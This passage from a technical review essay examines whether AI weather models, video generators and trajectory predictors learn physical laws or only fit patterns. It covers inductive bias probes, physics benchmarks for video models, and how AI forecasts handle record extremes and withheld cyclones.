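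For six-hour weather forecasts, current evidence suggests that the model and its training data limit accuracy more than noise or chaos does. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five well-known designs on ERA5 and fitted their losses with scaling laws that include no minimum loss. With the best of the five, ten times as much training reduced the loss by a factor of 3.2. Such a law can't hold forever, since it implies that enough training would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but these models were still too far from any minimum for the fits to need one.

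Limited training data may also explain the early flattening that Subramanian and colleagues found. Their two largest models processed the same ERA5 records about 6 and 14 times, and the team considers overfitting to these records the most likely reason. Measures against overfitting narrowed the gap between the largest model's training and test losses but didn't bring its loss down to the projected level.

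Particle physics has a clearer example of a limit set by measurement. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) found that more detailed information about a jet's particles lowers the limit that a network's loss approaches when it learns to identify the jet's origin. The loss still falls at about the same rate as data increases. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of limit as H(Y|X), the entropy of the answer Y given the input X. It is the same for a model of any size, but adding relevant information to X can lower it.

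When a process is random, the source itself limits prediction. For example, even a perfect detector and an ideal model would leave some uncertainty about the next particle in the radiation that forms a jet. Weather is harder to classify. If forecast errors grew at one fixed rate, the limit would come from measurement, because better instruments would always extend how far ahead weather could be predicted. Under the multi-scale butterfly effect, the limit would come from the weather itself, and better instruments would stop helping beyond a certain point. The absence of this effect in AI models doesn't settle which description is right, because their training data leave out the small motions that would produce it.

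## Whether accurate predictors learn the underlying laws

In 1609 Johannes Kepler reported that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravity produced the same ellipses and also applied to tides and falling apples. According to step 3 of the escape argument, a predictor trained on physical data learns the regularities of its source. Elliptical orbits and the law of gravity are both regularities of a solar system, but only the law is much use for anything besides orbits.

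Researchers need separate tests for whether a model predicts a trajectory, represents the state and uses the underlying law, because a model can do one of these without the others. A model predicts a trajectory if it correctly continues records like those it trained on. It represents the state if its internal activations contain the quantities that determine what happens next, such as velocity and mass. It uses the law if it applies those quantities to a new task, such as calculating forces after training only on positions.

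### The inductive bias probe

The planet model of Vafa and colleagues predicts positions almost perfectly. To find out whether it relies on Newtonian mechanics, they developed a test called the inductive bias probe. After training on only a few examples, a model has to rely on its inductive bias to answer new ones. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should prefer answers that depend on masses, relative positions and velocities. The probe works as follows:

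1. Choose a candidate world model, with a rule φ that gives the state φ(x) for each input x.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, with a different function of the state in each.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' answers on inputs outside those datasets.

The last step doesn't score accuracy, because several functions of the state may fit the same small dataset. When there are finitely many states and the answers are yes or no, the probe uses two measures:

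R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Here m is the fine-tuned model, and the probability is taken over all datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same output, and D-IB is high if inputs in different states get different outputs. A model that always outputs yes has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

For orbits, which have a continuous range of states, the team measured how well a model's answer for one orbit predicted its answer for another across 100 datasets. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as input. The planet model did poorly, giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in almost the same state.

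The team also tested one specific quantity, the force between a planet and its sun:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. In another, it was proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

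Symbolic regression returns a best formula even when none fits well, so the five formulas are better evidence that no simple law describes the model's answers than that the model contains five laws. The task may also have been harder than it looks, because the force is proportional to the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit and is therefore hard to infer from its positions. This doesn't explain why a formula would omit distance, which can be inferred from the positions.

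Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a network can predict well without learning the state. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move from the moves so far, and the top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. When they fine-tuned the networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. A network that only has to name a legal move doesn't need to distinguish between boards with the same legal moves. On the probe, the transformer trained on Othello games had about the same R-IB (0.70) as one that wasn't, and a lower D-IB (0.62 compared with 0.84).

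Prediction loss rewards a model for telling two states apart only if they lead to different continuations in the training data. A law usually also covers situations that the data doesn't include.

### Ellipses and forces

In their reply of February 2026, Liu and colleagues argue that the planet model failed because of how its makers set it up. They first criticise the use of 7,000 bins for each coordinate. Bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours in space, but a transformer begins training with unrelated random vectors for them and has to learn that they are close. In the finished planet model, the best linear reading of position from these vectors had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A circular orbit read this way came out as four blurred clouds, too imprecise for a law that depends on the square of the distance. According to the scaling law they fitted to small experiments with sine waves,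 doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good spatial map.

Continuous coordinates avoid this problem, but when the model predicts many steps from its own output, small errors accumulate and can send a predicted planet into the sun or out of the system. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the input positions during training, which taught the model to correct small mistakes. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size they tried.

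The improved model still didn't represent forces precisely. It fitted ellipses. Forces appeared only when the team cut the model's input from 100 positions to the latest two. Newton's laws explain the choice of two. Over a short interval Δt, a planet at position r moves approximately according to

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. With only two positions there is little curve to fit, but a model can calculate each of these terms. The team measured how well linear probes, simple formulas fitted to the model's activations, could recover each quantity:

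| Quantity | R² with two positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Selecting the model with the lowest prediction error would have meant choosing the one that fits ellipses.

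This gives critics of step 3 considerable support, because the researchers chose a window of two already knowing the form of Newton's laws. They call it a minimal assumption, and it is weaker than those in some earlier work. In 2023, for example, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. The assumption also fits much of physics, where the near future depends only on the recent past. But the right window depends on the problem. All the orbits in this experiment had the same central mass. If the mass had varied, the model would have needed at least three positions, because two show a planet's velocity but not how sharply its path is bending. A scientist studying an unknown process wouldn't know which window to use, and choosing one by prediction error would have led to the wrong choice here.

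In their reply, Liu and colleagues used linear probes to show that the activations contain the force, but they didn't test, as the original experiment did, whether the model would use it on a new task. They speculate that a model based on forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data. They also had to know what force was before they could look for it.

### Imitation and wrong constants in generated video

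The problem is harder for video models, which have to locate objects before they can apply any law. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls that moved, fell and collided in two dimensions. The generators did very well on situations like those in training but failed on speeds and sizes outside the training range, and larger models didn't fix this. Their videos instead resembled the closest training example, with closeness depending most on colour, then size, then velocity. For some time this was the standard evidence that video models imitate training examples rather than learn physical laws.

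More recent tests of commercial and open video generators have found failures that don't fit this description. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) requested particular physical constants, such as the strength of gravity, and measured the values in the resulting videos. A generator that imitated the nearest case would match requests within the range covered by its training data and produce the value at the edge of that range for requests beyond it. The requested values had no effect on two of the three generators they tested. For a thrown ball, CogVideoX produced smooth curves with a definite gravitational acceleration, but the value depended on the random seed, which sets the noise from which generation starts. In DynamiCrafter's videos, balls lost almost no height when they bounced, whatever bounciness the researchers requested.

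The curves had the right form for constant gravity, so the generators had learned something about how things fall, but they did not connect the request to the strength of gravity. The scenes were very plain computer drawings, unlike most of the video the generators trained on, which may have made the results worse.

Measuring gravity in a video normally requires knowing the scale and the frame rate. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by filming two objects at once. Two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps, for instance, should arrive together. If F₁ and F₂ are the quantities that should be equal, the score for most tasks is

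S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

Researchers gave six video generators the first frame of a real experiment, discarded videos that lacked the basic motion, and scored the rest on eight phenomena. No generator averaged more than 0.42, although all of them scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. Scores varied widely between phenomena. Google's Omni scored 0.85 for sliding blocks and 0.05 for momentum. A sliding-block video still scores 0.67 when one block takes twice as long as the other.

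Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, found similar unevenness across 40 tasks, including optics, magnetism and melting. The best of eight models scored 57.8 out of 100. All eight scored above 93 on connected vessels, where the liquid must settle at the same level, but they averaged only 26.6 on free fall. In a task where ice melts with a stone inside, no model scored any points for the physics. A video can show the correct final water level without correct dynamics, because the final state looks much the same in every such scene, whereas free fall requires the right timing throughout.

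### Two nearly identical scenes with opposite outcomes

A box at the edge of a table stays put if its balance point is a few millimetres short of the edge and falls if it is a few millimetres beyond. In *The Flip Test* (November 2026), Luo, Yu and colleagues collected 300 pairs of nearly identical images in which such a difference changes the outcome. They gave each image to 11 video models with a neutral description of the scene. Two vision-language models, which take images or video as input and answer in words, judged what happened in each generated video. A pair counted as correct only if both videos showed the right outcome, so guessing at random would score 25%.

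On the 150 real-world pairs, the best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, scored 31.3%. MiniMax-H3, at 25.3%, was the only other model above chance. The standard error of a random guesser's score on these pairs is about 3.5 percentage points, so even the best result is less than two standard errors above chance. On the simulated pairs, no model exceeded 5.3%. Scores were this low mainly because models showed the same outcome for both images in a pair, which guarantees that one is wrong. They did this in 89% of the simulated pairs with clear outcomes and 72% of the real ones.

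Only 59 of the 300 images in the half labeled "real-world" come from footage with a recorded outcome. The other 241 are edited photographs or staged synthetic stills, for which the researchers set the correct answer by how they made the image. The simulated half doesn't have this weakness, and the models did worse on it.

A model could also pass by changing its prediction whenever anything in the picture moved. As a control, the researchers shifted objects by the same distance without changing the outcome. All 11 models changed their predictions about as often for these control shifts as for shifts that changed the outcome. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model, changed its answer for 61% of the shifts that changed the outcome and 15% of the control shifts.

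Further comparisons show where the video models go wrong. Gemini 4 Argon, another vision-language model, solved 87.3% of the real-world pairs directly and 93.3% when it could write code to measure the image. Adding a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 predictions, so most of the difficulty in these scenes is measuring the state. The best video model could usually draw the correct outcome when Luo and colleagues stated it in the prompt, which raised the model's average over real and simulated pairs from 18.3% to 73.7%.

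These results are some evidence against the escape argument, because vision-language models, which learn from a great deal of human writing, did far better than models whose main task is to generate video. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, though, because the two kinds of model also differ in design and in what they output.

### A nonlinear law without a physics loss

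The most favourable evidence for video models also dates from November. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six video generators on 5,206 computer-rendered clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The loss compared generated video with the correct video and contained no equation of motion.

Without shaking or friction, a hanging lamp of effective length L at angle θ obeys

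θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

For small angles, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the time for one swing doesn't depend on how wide the swing is. For wider swings, sin θ is noticeably smaller than θ. The force pulling the lamp back is then weaker than the small-angle formula predicts, and the swing takes longer:

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

T₀ is the time for a very small swing, and θ₀ is the largest angle in radians. A 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° one, an effect called softening. Wide swings were rare in the training clips, and the nonlinear correction was 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement.

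The researchers then released the lamp from various angles with no earthquake. Five of the six generators reproduced the softening when given two seconds of earlier motion. To check that the generators weren't copying the timing of those two seconds, the researchers substituted a false history in which wide and narrow swings took equally long, and most of the softening remained.

Given a single image, only Wan, a generator from Alibaba, reproduced the effect, in three of four runs. HunyuanVideo left the lamp hanging motionless at 60°, as if there were no gravity, but swung it correctly when given two seconds of earlier video. A still image shows the lamp's position but not its velocity, so a model may have learned how a lamp swings and still fail because it can't work out the starting state.

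The results also differ from the imitation that Kang and colleagues reported. The training lamps had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. Three generators always produced faster swings than any in training for a 0.70-metre lamp, and slower swings than any in training for a 1.76-metre lamp, as they should. Wan's median error in length was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14–17% away.

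Earlier training on general video seems to have made the difference. Li and colleagues trained two other networks on the lamp clips alone. These networks had about half Wan's error on validation clips of lamps, and they reproduced the softening when they had a history. But they generalized less well than Wan. They extrapolated to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, compared with all 36 for Wan, and they merged scenes with three hanging objects into a single object in the middle.

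The experiment covers a narrow range of physics, with a fixed side view and mostly plain backgrounds. In an extension to a block rocking on the floor, the generated block lost only about a third of the speed it should have lost at each impact. Li and colleagues suggest that softening is easier to learn because it affects every swing, while an impact is over almost at once. They count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the network.

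### Physical information inside video models

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (June 2026), Esmati, Nath and colleagues instead examined the internal states of three diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise. They ran this process backwards from existing videos to obtain the states the model would have passed through to produce them. They then trained a linear classifier on those states to separate possible from impossible events, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen.

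For a small version of Wan, the classifier was right on 81% of videos on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It did no better than chance on the compressed video that the model takes as input, so the network itself must have made the information accessible. Similar probes could recover the starting position and speed of a thrown ball.

The paper describes these models as encoding physical plausibility even when their own videos are implausible, but its evidence that the videos are implausible comes from earlier studies, such as the one by Kang and colleagues. The classifier's success also does not mean that the generator uses the plausibility information. That information was easiest to read in the middle and later layers, but in two of the three models, adding noise to the early layers had the largest effect on how plausible the generated video looked to the classifier.

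V-JEPA follows LeCun's proposal to predict internal descriptions instead of pixels, and researchers can test it without training a classifier. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, borrowed a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. They showed V-JEPA two versions of a scene, one of them impossible, and measured its prediction error as each played. They scored the model as correct when its error was larger for the impossible version.

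V-JEPA was right for 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but only 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks. Untrained networks scored close to 50% on IntPhys. The model was good at detecting that an object had disappeared or changed shape, but in an analysis by type of event, it did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. For each property, the researchers used the length of preceding video that gave the best score, so the figures show the model's best performance.

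The result depends heavily on the benchmark. Garrido and colleagues found that even a version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials beat chance on IntPhys. The same version scored 54% when Su and colleagues tested it on IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark with realistic lighting, more natural obstructions and moving cameras. Their own V-JEPA, trained on video from children's head-mounted cameras, did no better than guessing. Its prediction error followed almost the same course in the possible and impossible versions of a scene, so small random differences decided the answer. Su and colleagues point out that the recordings contain far less than a child sees and nothing about the child's own movements. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what children's visual experience could teach a model.

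### How one model both passes and fails

Versions of Wan appear in most of these experiments, which makes it possible to compare the tests while changing the model relatively little:

| Experiment | What Wan had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Show opposite outcomes for two similar real-world images | 24.7% of pairs (chance is 25%) |
| Thozhiyoor and colleagues | Make two objects move consistently with each other | 0.42 out of 1 |
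| Gao and colleagues | Generate 40 kinds of physics experiment | 36 out of 100 |
| Li and colleagues | Continue a lamp's swing after fine-tuning on lamps | Reproduced the softening |
| Esmati and colleagues | Process videos while a classifier read its internal states | 81% (chance is 50%) |

In the three tests with poor results, Wan had to infer the state from an unfamiliar image, predict what would happen and generate the video, without fine-tuning for the task. An error at any stage leads to a wrong video. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Wan on thousands of examples of one system and often gave it two seconds of motion from which to infer the state. Before that fine-tuning, none of their six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Esmati and colleagues didn't require Wan to predict anything, and their classifier learned from labelled examples which features of Wan's internal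 states mattered. V-JEPA had a similar advantage, because it only had to respond to an outcome already shown in the video.

Minimising average error provides a much stronger training signal for learning that objects don't vanish than for learning exactly where a box tips over. Objects persist in almost every video, whereas the tipping position matters only in the rare clips where a box is close to tipping. Even in those clips, an error of a few millimetres changes very few pixels before the fall.

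Step 3 is therefore sound if "regularities" means patterns that improve prediction on the training data. These can include a real physical effect as faint as the softening of a lamp's swing. There is much less evidence that a model also learns laws in a form it can use elsewhere. Only one test described here checked this directly on physical data, and the planet model failed it. Liu and colleagues didn't apply that test to their two-position model, and Li and colleagues tested their generators only on further motion, so neither experiment shows whether a better-designed predictor would pass.

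## Weather models on record-breaking and unseen events

A physics-based weather model solves the same equations on a record-breaking day as on any other. A network trained on past weather doesn't have those equations, so it can forecast unprecedented weather only if what it learned also holds outside its training data. The experiments on orbits and lamps didn't settle whether it does. Weather allows a more direct test, because new records are set often and forecasters check every prediction against what happened.

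### Three kinds of novelty

Weather can be new to a model in three ways. An event may be stronger than any in the training data. An event of a familiar kind and strength may happen somewhere that has never had one like it. Or the climate may have changed, so even an ordinary day differs from ordinary days in the record.

A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of extreme rain in Dubai, uses "translocation" to mean forecasting an event in one region by learning from similar events in others. Because weather records are usually local, it is easy to confuse an event that is new to one region with one that is stronger than any recorded anywhere. The heat in London on 19 July 2022 broke the local record, but a global model's training data includes many hotter days in Iraq.

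Extremes have little influence on training, partly because the record is short. Most weather models learn from about 40 years of ERA5 data, and an event that strikes a given place once a century on average has a 67% chance of not occurring there in that time.

Averaging the error over the whole globe further reduces the influence of extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones cover about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's typical error were the same everywhere, doubling it at those points alone would raise the mean squared error by only 1.5%. Developers can give rare events more weight in the loss, but that doesn't help with events that never occur in the training data.

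### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans by deleting strong storms from the training data. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one training set, they removed every atmospheric state in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, and this threshold roughly corresponds to Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also made a control set of the same size by deleting other states at random.

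They trained five networks on each of five training sets and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, which the paper treats as Category 5:

| Strong cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All | Storms intensified, though somewhat too little |
| All, with a quarter of the data deleted at random | About the same |
| None | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
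| None in the Western Pacific | Many Western Pacific storms fell well below 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | Many North Atlantic storms fell well below 970 hPa |

The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast the first day of intensification with some skill, but their forecast storms then almost stopped strengthening near 988 hPa. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than that, they predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable. These networks were as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so the usual scores did not reveal the failure.

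The control set rules out a shortage of data as the cause. The training data also included many pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but the networks evidently learned little about tropical cyclones from them. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water.

Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law that tropical cyclones approximately obey above the lowest layer of the atmosphere:

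g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward pull of the pressure difference, where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the storm's centre and g the acceleration due to gravity. The right side is the outward push from the wind V circling the centre and from the Earth's rotation, which f represents. Storms in ERA5 satisfied the equation, but forecast storms did not within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. The networks trained on all the data could therefore forecast a Category 5 storm reasonably well without reproducing one of its basic force balances, much as the planet model predicted orbits without using the law of gravity.

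The experiment is unusually well controlled because the networks differed only in their training data and random starting weights. However, it covers only one older model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same limit because they learn in a similar way, but none of the studies described here repeated the deletions with a newer model.

### Familiar events in new places

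The two regional deletions in the table tested translocation, meaning whether a network can forecast strong storms in one region after training on strong storms only from other regions. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did much better on Western Pacific storms than networks trained without any strong cyclones, and on three of 13 storms they matched the networks trained on everything. This surprised the team because the inputs indirectly reveal location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

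Rainfall in Dubai in April 2024 was roughly twice the highest value for the region in the training data, yet GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS model forecast it up to eight days ahead. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, reports these results and the explanation that the models had seen dynamically similar events in other regions. This explanation fits the cyclone experiment, but it concerns a single storm and is less well supported than a finding from comparing networks trained on different data.

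If translocation is the right explanation, a model's training data can cover more than a local record suggests. Sun and colleagues recommend using the whole atmospheric state and events worldwide to judge whether an event is out-of-distribution, since comparing a single temperature with its local history can give the wrong answer.

### A changed climate

No observations exist of the weather in 2100, so researchers test AI models on a changed climate by comparing them with a physics-based model. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) did this for the storm that led to the 2017 emergency at California's Oroville Dam. The study measured how much forecasts of the storm changed when present conditions were replaced with a pre-industrial or future climate. Two of the AI models, AFNO and SFNO, lost almost the entire effect of the future climate within 24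 hours. In the pre-industrial case, the AI models' forecasts changed less than the physics-based model's.

These are old models, and the physics-based reference may be wrong about future storms. Sun and colleagues cite other work in which AI models kept fairly robust short-range skill under climate change. Short forecasts are also easier, because the starting state already contains much of the warming. A model that simulates decades has to predict the climate's response to conditions absent from its training data. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) treats this as an open problem.

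### Local records in 2018 and 2020

The largest comparison to favour physics-based models came out in April 2026. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid cell and calendar month. They then looked for values beyond those limits in later years. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can account for thousands of records.

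The study compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all days, the AI models were generally as accurate as HRES or better. On record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest in short forecasts. The AI models forecast too few records and made hot records too cool and cold records too warm. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each forecast had a "soft cap" near the most extreme value in training. The results for 2018 were similar.

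Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. But the team tested only deterministic models, which give one answer for each place and time, and two replies in October 2026 argued that this affects the result.

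### Why an average forecast misses records

A deterministic model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and tomorrow's high has an 80% chance of being 38 °C and a 20% chance of being 43 °C. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 39 °C, which is below the record. The model may encode the chance of a record internally, but it can't show that chance in a single predicted temperature. Over 100 such days, about 20 would break the record, and the model would forecast none of them.

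HRES simulates one possible future, so it can overshoot the average or fall short of it. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues therefore consider the comparison with HRES unfair and recommend comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent a range of possible outcomes (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, 2026).

Their argument explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but not why HRES came closer to the actual temperature when a record was broken. In the example, if the temperature reaches 43 °C, a forecast of the average is 4 °C too low. A single run picked at random from the same possibilities has an 80% chance of being 5 °C too low and a 20% chance of being right, so it is also 4 °C too low on average, and its root mean square error is larger. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as a finer grid or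 a more accurate starting state.

Another possible explanation is the choice of reference data. Zhang and colleagues scored most of the AI forecasts against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's own operational analysis, which is common practice. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid with the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three AI models beat HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES beat them when the reference was the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so the original finding on wind looks more secure.

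The soft cap is also weaker evidence than it appears. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even an ideal average forecast falls further short as researchers select more extreme outcomes, because those are the days on which the unpredictable part of the weather pushed in the same direction as the predictable part. If both parts follow normal distributions and are independent, the average shortfall on a day that is x degrees above normal is

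x · σᵤ² / (σₚ² + σᵤ²)

where σₚ² is the variance of the predictable part and σᵤ² that of the unpredictable part. If 10% of the variance is unpredictable, the forecast is on average 1 °C too low on a day 10 °C above normal and 1.5 °C too low on a day 15 °C above it. The shortfall grows in a straight line without any cap.

### Ensembles on record heat, cold and wind

Wessel and colleagues compared two Google DeepMind AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN (also known as WeatherNext 2), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every IFS-ENS member forecast, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for FGN.

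The physics-based ensemble did badly partly because its members were too similar. A simple statistical correction fitted to earlier forecasts cut the share of records it missed to 9–16%, matching the AI models. But the AI models still gave better probabilities. The Brier score measures this as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record fell, 0 if not). For records three days ahead, FGN scored 24% better than the uncorrected IFS-ENS, while the corrected version scored 14% better.

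These results depend on the data used to identify records. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI models' lead over IFS-ENS was inconsistent. Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with observations from 5,778 weather stations, where GenCast and FGN again outperformed IFS-ENS, but by a smaller margin. There, 50–52% of records exceeded every AI forecast, while 62–63% exceeded every IFS-ENS forecast.

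Van Velthoven and colleagues went further beyond the old records. They raised the threshold u above the record in steps and scored only the part of each forecast above it:

∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, x is the actual temperature, and the second term is 1 when x ≤ z and 0 otherwise. A forecast scores worse if it gives too little probability to heat that occurs or any probability to heat that doesn't. In forecasts two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than IFS-ENS at the old record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations of local variability beyond it.

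Most of that improvement came from fewer false alarms. IFS-ENS predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 cases in the year exceeded the record by that much, and FGN's forecasts for them were 18% worse than those of IFS-ENS by a standard measure of the whole distribution. The results for extreme cold are better evidence of skill in forecasting the events, since all four AI models reduced the error when extreme cold occurred. For wind, one model stayed ahead of IFS-ENS throughout, two lost their lead at the highest thresholds in longer forecasts, and a small version of GenCast was worse than IFS-ENS.

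Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to face similar difficulties, because training on ensembles doesn't add unseen weather to the data. Physics World reports that they are now testing such models. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation. These comparisons show that AI ensembles can handle many local temperature records, but that may require only translocation, since a local record may resemble weather that the model has seen elsewhere. For that reason, none of the comparisons repeats the deletion experiment.

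### Strong cyclones in the newest models

Chalumeau and colleagues tested GenCast, FGN and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 on 178 tropical cyclones from 2021–2023 and 2025. For 2025, they compared IFS-ENS with versions of GenCast and FGN adapted to operational data. FGN gave a higher probability than IFS-ENS to the storm's actual position in about 90% of the 41 storms that qualified for this test, and GenCast did so in 78%.

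GenCast and FGN both improved on IFS-ENS by a larger percentage in the regions around cyclones than over the globe, which suggests that they are useful beyond ordinary weather. This measure covered pressure, winds and the height of pressure surfaces. For peak winds, however, both AI models' short and medium-range forecasts were too weak, while the average error of IFS-ENS stayed within 10%. The two AI ensembles also had too little spread, so the actual wind was too often stronger than in any member.

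The models reproduced how a storm's wind and pressure vary together, but not how extreme each should become. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.88 in the operational analysis, −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.84 in GenCast's. FGN learned this link even though its training loss scores each variable at each location separately and so never directly rewarded it.

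All these models trained on a record that includes strong cyclones, so the results don't contradict those of Sun and colleagues. The models' weak winds may come partly from ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones supports this explanation. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, it trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as atmospheric analyses, and its intensity forecasts beat those of HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model. It did so with a coarser input grid than global models use.

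Cyclones can also take unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Generating Hurricane Harvey

The most direct challenge to the claim that networks can't go beyond the extremes in their data comes from StormGen, a model that takes the first hours of a storm and generates many possible continuations. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained it on hourly rainfall in southeast Texas. They withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, and then generated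 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the actual duration and peak.

For Harvey, StormGen received one hour of rain and produced 64 continuations. They lasted 32 to 96 hours, while the available record of the storm covers 71 hours. Over two catchments north of central Houston, the median rainfall in the first 24 hours was 268 mm, 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data.

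Tsao and colleagues had StormGen generate a storm from an extreme category, which they had defined from the training data. They didn't give it Harvey's duration or intensity, but unlike a forecasting model, it didn't have to work out from the weather that an extreme storm was coming. Because they withheld storms based on their combination of duration and intensity, the remaining data may also have included storms as long or as intense as the withheld ones. The experiment shows that a network can generate plausible storms outside a boundary in its data, but not that it can predict when one will happen. StormGen's bias towards long, wet storms also makes its output unsuitable for estimating how often such storms occur.

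### Remedies and their assumptions

If the record contains no Category 5 storms, researchers can simulate some and add them to the training data. This assumes the simulated storms are realistic. Sun and colleagues prefer physics-based simulations to generative models, which at the time hadn't been shown to produce realistic extremes stronger than those they trained on. Placing an artificial storm in a realistic global atmosphere is also difficult.

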